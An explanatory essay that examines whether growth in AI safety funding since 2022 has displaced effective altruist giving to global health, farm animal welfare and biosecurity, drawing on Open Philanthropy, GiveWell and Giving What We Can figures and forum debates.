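# Whether AI safety has crowded out other effective altruist causes

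## What the dispute is about, and what would count as crowding out

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how their money and working time can help others most, and then give or work accordingly. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Effective altruists have always disagreed about which problems deserve the money. Since 2022 many of them have argued, mostly on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, about whether AI safety has grown at the expense of other causes.

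The dispute involves four causes. Global health work consists largely of cheap treatments for people in poor countries. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, describe a typical large grant of $61.4 million to Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive drugs during the malaria season in Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Chad and Togo. Animal welfare work mostly concerns farm animals. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, recommended $650,000 for Innovate Animal Ag, which helps egg companies identify male chicks before they hatch so that the companies don't have to kill them afterwards. Biosecurity is work against catastrophic pandemics. According to the Longterm Wiki, its funders pay for affordable respirators and for genetic sequencing that detects new pathogens.

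AI safety work aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI through technical research, policy work and training. The Center for AI Safety, one of the groups Open Philanthropy supported, issued a statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many of the field's leading researchers signed it.

### How the complaint arose

In April 2022, Young asked forum readers to test a claim circulating on Twitter that effective altruists had demoted global development (*EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence*). Most of the evidence Young already had pointed the other way. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists, no cause had a higher average rating than global poverty. It also received more money than any other cause from Open Philanthropy and from Giving What We Can's donors. But Young suspected that prominent effective altruists discussed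 poverty less than they discussed AI or animals.

Replies to Young's post were mixed. One commenter checked the agenda of a Boston conference and found that the Twitter thread's claim about it was false. Animal welfare had six talks, global health had five, and AI had four and a panel discussion. Another commenter, who had returned to the movement in 2020 after some years away, had met people whose profiles listed global health but who said they were switching to AI. One agenda and one person's conversations are weak evidence either way. They also concern attention and careers, whereas Young's figures concerned ratings and money. People on the forum still answer one kind of evidence with another.

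Seventeen months later, the FTX Future Fund, a large source of money for AI safety and pandemic prevention, was gone, and the debate had shifted to whether effective altruism and AI safety should separate. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Barnes (2023) discussed MacAskill's suggestion that AI safety should have its own movement. Barnes expressed great uncertainty but preferred that AI safety grow among machine-learning researchers, while effective altruists built up their other causes and their general work on how to do good. AI safety would then be roughly like global health, a field that effective altruists contribute to but that exists without them.

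A commenter under Barnes's post worried that people working in global health would leave effective altruism, having met some at the movement's conferences who wondered whether they still belonged. The same commenter put effective altruists' spending on global health in 2021 at $400 million, against nearly $70 billion of development assistance for health worldwide. If every effective altruist dollar left global health, the field would therefore lose well under 1% of its aid money. Particular programmes would be affected far more, though. Berger and Oehlsen credit donations directed by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a large part of the worldwide expansion of seasonal malaria drugs.

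The argument reached the general press in 2026 through politics. Nolan and Forlini reported that Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism in September for spreading alarm about AI, and many readers probably first encountered the movement as one about AI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied in November in an AFP story published by eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He agreed that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but said that global health and development had received much more money for many years. The complaint appeared in the magazine *Jacobin* the same month.

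Critics hold that money, talented people and attention have moved away from causes with measurable results and into AI safety, whose results may be impossible to judge for decades. They say this hurts the global poor and farm animals, as well as newcomers who want to help them but find everyone talking about AI instead.

Defenders reply that people who promised to support whatever does the most good should switch causes when their view of the evidence changes, and that advanced AI endangers the global poor along with everyone else. Many also dispute the facts, saying that global health still gets more money and that much of what AI safety gained would not have gone to malaria programmes anyway.

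### Who decides, and by what test

The largest single source of the money is a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, which directs donations to cost-effective global health programmes, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). The two organisations remain closely tied. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's. But GiveWell has many other donors, so a cut by Open Philanthropy does not reduce funding for the charities GiveWell recommends by the same percentage.

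Coefficient Giving (2025) chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and tractability is how much additional money would help. Lead poisoning did well on all three. It accounts for around a million deaths a year, and philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, blood lead levels there fell by roughly 30%.

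The criteria are stand-ins. What a funder following this method wants to know is how much good the marginal dollar will do, meaning the next dollar given, which may achieve more or less than the average dollar before it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by a group that gives careers advice, makes the link explicit by turning the three parts into quantities that multiply together:

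- the good done by solving one per cent of the problem;
- the percentage of the problem solved by a one per cent increase in resources;
- the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources.

When the factors are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. The last factor can differ enormously between causes. 80,000 Hours compared about $300 billion a year of spending on global health with less than $100 million on factory farming.

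Part of AI safety's appeal was that hardly anyone funded it. As money arrives, that advantage shrinks, and unless the problem comes to look more important or more tractable in the meantime, donors applying the same test ought to start giving elsewhere.

Dividing money among comparable causes is fairly mechanical. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, imagines a funder choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, and childhood cancer in rich countries, which killed about 7,420. Preventive malaria drugs cost between $5 and $6.50 per child per year. The funder starts with the best malaria opportunities and gives to cancer only when another dollar spent on malaria would save no more children than a dollar spent on cancer.

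A funder's cost-effectiveness bar is the minimum good per dollar it must expect from a grant before making it. Open Philanthropy measures this in multiples of the good done by giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), a bar of 1,000x means that each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to that person, which for a health programme means providing a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. At 2,000x, the programme must provide that year for $50, so fewer programmes qualify. A charity can therefore lose its grant without becoming any less effective, if the funder raises its bar because it has less money or has found better uses for it.

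Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that it applied this bar only to outcomes for humans within its health and wellbeing work. For farm animals and the far future it practised "worldview diversification", dividing the budget among different moral outlooks instead of ranking every grant on one list. So people decide by judgement, not by formula, how much goes to malaria and how much to AI. If AI safety has crowded out global health at Open Philanthropy, it did so through that decision.

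Open Philanthropy divides its giving into two portfolios, which it describes in *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios*. The Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio covers global health, but also farm animal welfare, scientific research and several kinds of policy work, including land use reform. The Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio, called "Longtermism" until 2023, covers AI safety, biosecurity, forecasting and training people for such work.

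The two portfolio totals can't settle the dispute, because they don't separately show two of the causes said to have been crowded out, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Funding for farm animal welfare could fall by half in a year when the first portfolio grew. Biosecurity is in the same portfolio as AI, so a large rise in AI grants could increase that portfolio's total even as biosecurity grants fell. A commenter on the forum copy of Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 complained that it discussed the split between the portfolios but not the split between humans and animals within the first one.

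Good Ventures lists its grants individually, with a focus area for each, so outsiders can reconstruct some of the detail, but not all of it. For example, a $582,000 grant to an organisation called FABRIC in November 2024 is labelled only "Global Catastrophic Risks", which could mean AI, biosecurity or both.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say AI safety has crowded out another cause may mean that the cause's share of funding fell, that the dollar amount it received fell, or that it received less than it would have if AI safety had not grown. Only the third is crowding out. It is also the hardest to establish, because there is no record of the grants funders would otherwise have made.

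Suppose a funder gives $70 million to health and $30 million to AI one year, then $90 million to health and $110 million to AI the next. Health's share has dropped from 70% to 45%, but health charities have received $20 million more. A critic could correctly cite the smaller share, and a defender the larger amount, but we can't tell from either figure whether AI crowded out health. That depends on what the funder would have done with the extra $80 million if AI funding had stayed at $30 million.

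| What the funder would have done instead | Health would have received | Effect of AI's growth on health |
|---|---|---|
| Given all of the $80 million to health | $170 million | $80 million lost |
| Given half of it to health and saved the rest | $130 million | $40 million lost |
| Saved all of it, or never had it | $90 million | None |
| Kept its total giving at $100 million | $70 million | $20 million gained |

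The case in the last row could happen, for example, if interest in AI brought the funder a new donor, who then agreed to pay for some health work as well. In the row above it, the extra money might come from someone who cares about AI and would never have paid for a malaria drug.

Like a fall in share, a fall in dollars does not prove crowding out. If the funder lost half its fortune and cut everything in proportion, health would drop from $70 million to $35 million and AI from $30 million to $15 million. None of the money health lost would have gone to AI.

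Which row is realistic depends heavily on the donor. According to Coefficient Giving, Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. They can increase the budget in any one year, but because they mean to spend a finite fortune, the money they give to AI safety now could otherwise have gone to health, animals, or a later AI grant. Some displacement is therefore close to certain, though it is unclear what was displaced. A donor who would otherwise give nothing does not displace other donations by giving to AI safety.

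Careers work the same way. A count of people working on AI safety will include both malaria researchers who changed fields and computer science graduates who would otherwise have joined a bank, but only the researchers are a loss to global health. Telling them apart requires evidence of what people intended to do before they changed course. Some of that evidence exists for the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which published its reasons when it reduced its support for GiveWell in 2023.

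## Why Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell in 2023

Two years before the cut, Open Philanthropy was planning a large increase. It had given $100 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2020. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, announced $300 million for 2021 and tentative plans for $500 million in each of the next two years (Berger, 2021). He explained that GiveWell had found many more programmes worth funding and that Open Philanthropy expected to have more to give away. Open Philanthropy therefore lowered its bar for GiveWell's recommendations by about 20%. GiveWell (2023) wrote that it had aimed to direct $1 billion a year by 2025, about half of it from Open Philanthropy.

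Open Philanthropy first reduced its support in July 2022, after a fall in share prices had cut its available assets by about 40%. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) set that year's support at $350 million instead of $500 million. The amount might have been lower if GiveWell had not been on track to find at least $600 million of programmes that did eight or more times as much good per dollar as cash gifts to the global poor. Open Philanthropy had expected it to find about $430 million. Berger and Favaloro did not give AI safety as a reason for the reduction.

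By April 2023, GiveWell expected $250 million for the year. When a forum reader asked why the forecast was so uncertain, Arjmand, who ran GiveWell's forecasting model, answered that Open Philanthropy was reconsidering how to divide its money among causes, and that its future support might be hundreds of millions of dollars a year or very little. In October, Berger and Oehlsen announced $300 million over three years. GiveWell divided this evenly and counted $100 million for 2023, a fifth of what Open Philanthropy had planned in 2021.

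### What the higher bar did to GiveWell's grants

The immediate reason Berger and Oehlsen gave was that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for health and wellbeing grants from 1,100–1,200x to slightly over 2,000x. Because Open Philanthropy values a year of healthy life at $100,000, the most it would pay for one fell from roughly $87 (using the middle of the earlier range) to about $50. A programme that provided a healthy year for $70 would have met the bar in 2022 but not in 2023.

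For programmes that raise incomes, Open Philanthropy counts proportional gains. An extra dollar raises a $50,000 income by 0.002%. The new bar was 2,000 times that, or 4%, so each dollar had to do the equivalent of raising four people's incomes by about 1% for a year.

Berger and Favaloro had already explained, with an invented example, why a higher bar hurts GiveWell more than other grantees. A charity that distributes bednets achieves 1,100x with its first $10 million and 1,000x with its next $10 million, because it can move on to another district with slightly less malaria. A charity researching malaria treatments achieves 2,000x with its first $10 million but only 500x with its next, because it runs out of qualified scientists to hire. At a bar of 950x, the funder gives the bednet charity $20 million and the research charity $10 million. The bednet charity loses half its money at 1,050x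 and all of it at 1,150x, while the research charity still gets its $10 million.

In April 2023, GiveWell's median forecast was that donors other than Open Philanthropy would give it $421 million in 2024, compared with about $117 million five years earlier. Since those donors would fund the best programmes anyway, Open Philanthropy's money made a difference only to programmes near GiveWell's cost-effectiveness threshold. Farm animal welfare has few other large donors, so some of its best projects would have gone unfunded without Open Philanthropy.

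The cut was also partly administrative, because GiveWell's funding was the easiest to withdraw. Open Philanthropy had already promised its own programme officers about 75% of what it expected to spend on in-house health and wellbeing programmes in 2024. Berger and Oehlsen accepted that some in-house grants would probably fall below the new bar, whereas GiveWell applied its own bar much more strictly. They estimated that GiveWell's marginal programmes might fall short of Open Philanthropy's bar by up to 30%, which they considered within the margin of error.

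### How much of this was AI safety

Berger and Oehlsen attributed the higher bar to a fall in assets, growing opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks, and new programmes within the health and wellbeing portfolio. They did not say how much each contributed.

Only the growth of catastrophic-risk work could count as AI safety crowding out other causes, and that work also includes biosecurity. The new health and wellbeing programmes covered air pollution in South Asia, foreign aid policy, innovation policy, research on diseases of poor countries, and effective altruist groups concerned with health and wellbeing. Money that moved from bednets to tuberculosis drugs, for example, was still meant to help the global poor.

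GiveWell faced substantial competition from other programmes in Open Philanthropy's health and wellbeing portfolio. Berger and Oehlsen expected the portfolio's total spending to stay at roughly its 2021 level for a couple of years, while GiveWell's part fell from $300 million in 2021 to $100 million a year. If the total was flat, the other programmes had about $200 million more a year, though this figure is rough because GiveWell carried some of its 2021 money forward.

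The right comparison for crowding out is what Open Philanthropy had expected to give to health and wellbeing, rather than what it gave in 2021, because it had expected its whole portfolio to grow. Berger and Oehlsen acknowledged that health and wellbeing would now get less than they had anticipated, partly because catastrophic-risk opportunities had grown. They didn't publish the earlier expectation, so outsiders can't calculate the shortfall.

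The fall in assets explains less of the second reduction than it seems to.

| Date | Assets compared with the end of 2021 | Health and wellbeing bar | Support for GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | About 40% lower | 1,100–1,200x | $350 million for the year |
| October 2023 | About a third lower | Slightly over 2,000x | $100 million a year |
| March 2024 | About a quarter lower | About 2,000x | $100 million a year |

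Open Philanthropy had somewhat more money in October 2023 than when it decided on $350 million, yet its bar for funding had nearly doubled. Most of the additional rise probably came from other uses for the money, whether in catastrophic risk or in the newer health programmes. The 2022 calculation may also have been too generous, or Open Philanthropy may have become more cautious after large swings in its assets in between.

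### The review of the two portfolios

For most of Open Philanthropy's history, its two portfolios hardly competed for money. Catastrophic-risk work had received about 30% of all funding through 2022. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that a shortage of good projects had limited this work more than a shortage of money. By 2022 it could use more money, but Open Philanthropy lost almost half its assets that year. That autumn, Open Philanthropy decided to reconsider how it divided money between the portfolios, and staff began preparing a recommendation for Tuna and Moskovitz.

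Then, in November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which exposed fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and ended the FTX Future Fund. Bankman-Fried had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy had predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) called this prediction very wrong in hindsight. Without the fund, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of all future philanthropic money for catastrophic risks by more than half.

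Berger argued that this made each remaining dollar more than twice as valuable. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns are logarithmic. If a field's total funding is *F* and the good it does is *k* ln *F*, where *k* is a constant, then one more dollar does *k*/*F* of good. If funders had been expected to spend $40 billion and will now spend $18 billion, the marginal dollar becomes 40/18, or about 2.2, times as valuable, because the projects that the missing $22 billion would have paid for still need funding.

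The formula is only a default assumption, and the doubling is relative to what Open Philanthropy had believed before FTX collapsed. Neither shows that a dollar spent on AI safety does more good than a dollar spent on malaria. A funder who had never expected Bankman-Fried's billions would have had little reason to change anything.

Open Philanthropy was moving money towards AI safety and biosecurity partly because those fields had just lost much of their funding, so some of the money would replace what they had lost. The decision was therefore not purely an expansion of AI safety at the expense of other causes, as critics describe it, although the effect on a malaria charity that loses its grant is the same.

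Berger also had reasons specific to AI. Governments were passing laws and setting up AI safety institutes, which made the problem look more tractable. The public was paying far more attention to it, but other philanthropists were still giving little. AI's rapid progress had also led Berger to expect larger effects from it. In October, a forum reader had asked whether Open Philanthropy had been waiting for better catastrophic-risk projects or had changed its priorities, and Berger's account five months later suggests it had done both.

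After the review, Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if staff could find good enough projects. Its support for GiveWell would stay at $100 million a year, and in-house work such as global health research and farm animal welfare would hold steady or grow. Open Philanthropy intended to revisit these allocations before the end of 2026.

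Open Philanthropy also raised its standard for funding AI safety groups. It paused most new catastrophic-risk commitments after FTX collapsed, then announced the end of the pause in early 2023 in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. There, Holden Karnofsky, then its other co-chief executive, estimated that only about 55% of the money granted over the previous 18 months would have met the new standard. He still expected total spending to stay flat or rise, because good projects were multiplying. Berger later put their growth at around 50% a year and attributed it to the growing number of people in the field. Open Philanthropy was paying to train and recruit many of those people, so its earlier grants helped create the demand for later ones.

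### Whether the money moved in 2023

AI safety does not seem to have simply taken GiveWell's money, because catastrophic-risk grants did not jump in 2023. Berger wrote in March 2024 that they had not "increased much yet" and that the expansion so far had mostly been in staff.

Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety funding even seems to have shrunk. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a 2024 review of its grants database, found $28 million of grants for that year, down from a peak in 2022. Excluding grants for testing AI models, the fall was about 80%. The count may contain errors, and it leaves out AI policy and training. But Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back, and added that staff had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. All three people on the earlier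 technical grantmaking team had left for other jobs in 2021, according to Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team*.

Some forum readers thought Open Philanthropy was spending too little on AI. One of them, commenting on its March 2024 report, estimated that it had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, less than 1% of the more than $20 billion it could eventually give away. The reader said that even doubling this would be far too conservative for anyone who expected transformative AI within ten years. Open Philanthropy replied that the main obstacle was a lack of staff. The reader suggested granting more money per hour of staff time.

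That exchange weakens the simplest version of the complaint. If Open Philanthropy couldn't hire enough people to spend more on AI safety, it couldn't have immediately spent the money that GiveWell lost on AI safety instead. But Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they wanted to keep their options open. A dollar withheld from GiveWell in 2023 might pay for an AI grant in 2026, or for bednets, so we can't rule out crowding out by looking only at the 2023 grants.

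### How GiveWell and forum readers responded

In its October response, GiveWell attributed Open Philanthropy's smaller health and wellbeing budget to the fall in assets and a shift towards other areas. It said Open Philanthropy's opinion of GiveWell's recommendations had not changed. GiveWell had no settled view on whether Open Philanthropy's in-house health grants did more good than its own.

In GiveWell's *Responses to Board comments* (2023), staff explained that with $1 billion a year they would have funded programmes at least six times as cost-effective as cash gifts, but that they were now requiring ten times. They had also become more hesitant about grants of around $100 million, since each would take up more of a smaller budget. To limit the drop in funding, GiveWell was spreading Open Philanthropy's gifts from the previous two years over several more years, which Open Philanthropy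 had agreed to.

GiveWell expected to leave some programmes unfunded that could save a life for roughly $7,500. Open Philanthropy's new annual rate of support is $250 million below its support in 2022. That money could have saved about 33,000 lives a year if all of it had gone to such programmes, but the net loss depends on what Open Philanthropy does with it instead.

Other donors did not make up the difference. *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023* (Rasool 2025) compares the $355 million that GiveWell raised that year with its median forecast of $581 million. About $150 million of the gap came from Open Philanthropy, partly because GiveWell chose to spread the new commitment evenly. The other $75 million was a shortfall in donations from everyone else, which had barely changed since 2022. Berger and Oehlsen had relied on those donors to fund the best programmes.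 The donors could still do so, but the expected growth that would have let them fund many more had not happened.

On the forum, one reader of the October announcement argued that GiveWell should get no additional money because farm animal welfare did far more good per dollar. Others replied that this depends on how much a donor values animals compared with people, and how certain the donor wants to be of results. One also doubted that animal groups could absorb $300 million without harm. To readers who put animals first, a debate over malaria and AI omits the best use of the money.

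Berger and Oehlsen had warned that the $300 million could be their last large commitment to GiveWell if its programmes proved less cost-effective than Open Philanthropy's other options. But in January 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) told newsletter readers that it was renewing and increasing its support for GiveWell.

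## Where the money went from 2022 to 2026, cause by cause

Open Philanthropy gave 70% of its money through 2022 to health and wellbeing and 30% to catastrophic risks. The split for 2022 alone may have been quite different, so comparing these cumulative shares with a single later year can be misleading.

Annual figures for each cause are incomplete. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has published totals for AI safety and biosecurity from 2024 onwards. For other causes, the best substitute is Giving What We Can's yearly survey of organisations that raise or direct donations. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) covers 2024, and *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) covers 2025. Both give rounded percentages for each cause. The estimates below for animals and for all global health come from multiplying these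 percentages by Coefficient's total giving, about $650 million in 2024 and $1 billion in 2025.

| Source and cause | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient: technical AI safety only | Missing | $28M (estimated) | $46M (published) | $157M (published) | Missing |
| Coefficient: AI safety, including security and field-building | Missing | Missing | $168M (published) | $351M (published) | Over $1B (published forecast) |
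| Coefficient: biosecurity | Missing | Missing | $30M (published) | $65M (published) | Over $150M, part of year (published) |
| Coefficient: farm animal welfare | Missing | Missing | $65M (estimated) | $100M (estimated) | Missing |
| Coefficient: all global health | Missing | Missing | $260M (estimated) | $350M (estimated) | Missing |
| Coefficient: GiveWell's recommendations only | $350M (published) | $100M (published) | $100M (published) | $100M (published) | $1B commitment (published) |
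| Other donors: GiveWell | $250M (estimated) | $255M (published) | $315M (published) | $516M (published) | Missing |

The timing doesn't fit a simple transfer from malaria to AI. Support for GiveWell fell in 2023, before AI safety grants had grown much. AI grants grew most in 2025 and 2026, when global health funding also grew. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by over 50% in 2025, and Berger wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that nearly every fund would have a larger budget in 2026. But Berger added that Coefficient still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Global health may therefore be getting less than it would have without AI safety, even as its funding rises.

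### AI safety

Berger attributed the 2025 jump in technical grants to better AI models, which had made safety methods easier to test. As a result, he said, the field was short of money and people rather than useful research directions. Open Philanthropy invited proposals and simplified its approval process, then made more than 200 grants.

In the same March 2026 letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year. Grantmakers had to choose between expanding existing groups and helping to start new ones. New groups take far more staff time per dollar at first, but Berger thought they could absorb more money later and was willing to accept slower growth in the meantime.

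The warning was soon out of date. Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it had committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, so the forecast of over $1 billion for the year is well founded. Staff had shortened their investigations, and a typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who proposed it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to start an institute. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

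These are commitments, and many cover several years, so spending by AI safety groups will probably rise less steeply in 2026 than the commitments do. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years.

### Global health

Open Philanthropy's last commitment to GiveWell ran out in 2025, and GiveWell had not expected another. But in December, Coefficient set aside $175 million for 2026. GiveWell (2025) reported two reasons. Good Ventures had more money and wanted to spend it faster. Coefficient also now considered GiveWell's weakest grants about as good as its other global health options, although in 2023 it had thought they might fall short of its funding bar.

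By July 2026 the $175 million had grown to $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). That is twice the support Open Philanthropy had planned in 2021 for each of the following two years. GiveWell expected to make about $1 billion of grants in 2026 from all its donors' money, so some of Coefficient's commitment will probably pay for grants in later years.

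GiveWell has also become less selective. It sets its cost-effectiveness threshold so that it expects to be able to fund every programme above it. The threshold fell from ten times GiveWell's cash-based benchmark in 2023 to eight times by November 2025, and GiveWell lowered it to six times in 2026. It estimated that this latest change might add around $90 million of grants in 2026.

Money is therefore less scarce for GiveWell than it was. A grant at the new threshold does three quarters as much good per dollar as one at the old threshold. The new threshold, six times, is the one GiveWell's staff would have used in 2023 if they had had $1 billion a year, though reaching it now does not help people who went without treatment in the meantime. GiveWell still says needs far exceed its expected funding.

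In January 2025, the US government froze much of its foreign aid, including about $15 billion a year for global health. Moore and Hoeijmakers cite a forecast by GiveWell researchers that global health funding from all sources could fall by 35%. When a government stops paying for a good malaria programme, GiveWell gains a strong candidate for a grant, which should raise its funding threshold. The threshold fell anyway, apparently because GiveWell's money grew faster than the list of strong programmes its staff could find.

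The cuts probably also brought in some of that money. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), returning donors gave 77% more than the year before. A forum reader suggested to Moore that news of the cuts had prompted some of the donations, but Moore was unsure how much the cuts had mattered. GiveWell classified only $53 million of its 2025 grants as direct responses to the cuts. Coefficient Giving later started a $165 million fund to help poorer countries pay for their own health systems. It also announced its largest grant, $276 million with GiveWell for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

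### Animal welfare

Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) gives only one total, "over $400 million" for people and farm animals together. It doesn't say how much went to each, the same omission a forum commenter had complained about two years earlier.

Moore's percentages suggest that animals received about $100 million from Coefficient in 2025, up from $65 million in 2024. These estimates are rough because both years' shares are given as "about 10%". If the true shares were 12% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, the amount would hardly have changed. Oehlsen wrote that Coefficient was "significantly growing" its giving to farm animal welfare in 2026, but gave no amount.

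Few other donors could make up for a cut. By the same rough method, everyone except Coefficient gave about $10 million to animal welfare in 2024 and $50 million in 2025. The Animal Welfare Fund, one of the better-known alternatives, is small. *May 2022 to March 2024* (Linch 2024) reports $7.1 million in grants from the fund over 23 months. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* lists another $2.5 million, after a pause in grantmaking that ended in August.

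A single funder's preferences can therefore change the whole field for reasons unrelated to AI. Good Ventures stopped funding some kinds of animal work in 2024, and although interest in AI was rising at the time, AI was not the cause.

### Biosecurity and the smaller catastrophic risks

Biosecurity funding has grown almost as fast as AI safety funding. AI safety received between five and six times as much as biosecurity from Coefficient Giving in both 2024 and 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) says staff expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. They had directed more than $150 million by the time Oehlsen wrote.

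Since at least 2024, concern about AI seems to have drawn money into biosecurity rather than out of it, though it was not the only reason for the funding. The request for proposals sought tests of whether AI models can help experts create dangerous pathogens, and safeguards against this misuse. Staff also wanted cheap air filters and stockpiles of protective equipment, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

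Groups working on other catastrophes have done worse. When the forum user Jacco compiled grants data in 2025, a commenter pointed out that several well-known organisations had shrunk. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, "had to massively downsize", and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had also become smaller.

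Jacco's breakdown showed AI funding rising and other catastrophic-risk funding roughly flat over about five years, which seemed to contradict this. But it covered only Open Philanthropy's grants, so the shrinking groups may have lost money from other donors. Funding could also have moved between subjects within a flat total. In its 2026 request, for example, Coefficient listed emergency food production and food stockpiles among the subjects it was much less likely to fund. An organisation like ALLFED gains little from more biosecurity funding if the funder prefers masks and air filters.

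### Why the datasets disagree

These figures easily mislead. In a post, Jacco first concluded that effective altruist grantmaking had been falling since 2022 and that AI and other long-term causes were now crowding out global health. But the 2025 figures behind this were projections, and for GiveWell, Jacco had doubled the grants published for the first half of the year.

Readers soon found problems. GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million that year, $155 million more than the projection. Open Philanthropy's database seemed to be missing as much as half of its catastrophic-risk spending for 2025, because some grants appear late or not at all. Jacco added the missing money and some missing donors, then withdrew the conclusion that total funding was falling. GiveWell's funding now looked steady, though it was not keeping up with total funding.

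Another commenter calculated the changes from 2022 to 2024, leaving out the unreliable 2025 projections. Funding fell by 9% for global health, 13% for long-term causes, which include AI safety, and 23% for animal welfare. It would be odd for long-term causes to shrink more than global health if AI safety was crowding out other causes in those years. The figures fit the complaint about animals better, although we can't tell from them why animal funding fell.

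Donors missing from the data affect the estimates for AI safety most. Moore estimates that, outside Coefficient and GiveWell, the share of money going to catastrophic risks fell from about 30% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. This may not mean that smaller donors were losing interest, because the 2025 total leaves out Macroscopic Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, both of which fund AI safety. A Macroscopic representative had told Moore and Hoeijmakers that it might give close to $40 million that year across its causes. Adding even part of that would shrink the apparent fall.

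The categories also changed between the two surveys. The 2024 survey put 20% of Open Philanthropy's money under "meta charities", which support other charities or recruit people, and another 20% under catastrophic risks. The catastrophic-risk share comes to about $130 million, but Open Philanthropy's own totals for AI safety and biosecurity add up to $198 million. The meta category probably included some AI training and recruitment. The 2025 survey dropped the meta category, so part of the rise in Coefficient's catastrophic-risk share, from 20% to 50%, is relabelling.

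One organisation can have several correct totals. In 2025 GiveWell raised $616 million but made only $418 million of grants, because it likes to start each year with enough money for that year's grants. It reports $427 million "directed", which also includes gifts that donors earmarked for particular charities on its advice. Moore uses about $490 million, leaving out Coefficient's contribution to avoid counting it twice. For 2024, GiveWell counted $100 million from Open Philanthropy, while *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) reports the $87 million that Open Philanthropy directed that year.

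### Jacobin's case against the movement

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), by Jacob Davis, makes the most prominent recent use of such figures. Davis has some sympathy for effective altruism's original idea and for charities that distribute bednets, but argues that the movement now mainly pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for its own members, who mostly come from the tech industry. As evidence, Davis cites about $840 million of Coefficient's 2025 grants, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, "overwhelmingly in AI safety", and about $150 million to global health and development.

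The first of these amounts is credible. It is close to Moore's estimate of half of $1 billion, and Coefficient's own $351 million for AI safety would be about 70% of it. The health figure is probably much too low. Davis used a public database of grants that total $840 million, but Coefficient directed more than $1 billion that year. Berger had warned in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy's published grants generally left out money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures. In 2025 that money came to over $200 million, enough to explain the gap. Some of it was for health, including a fund against lead poisoning that had raised $104 million to spend over four years. Moore estimates all of Coefficient's global health giving at about $350 million, though that may include research and policy work that the database puts in other categories.

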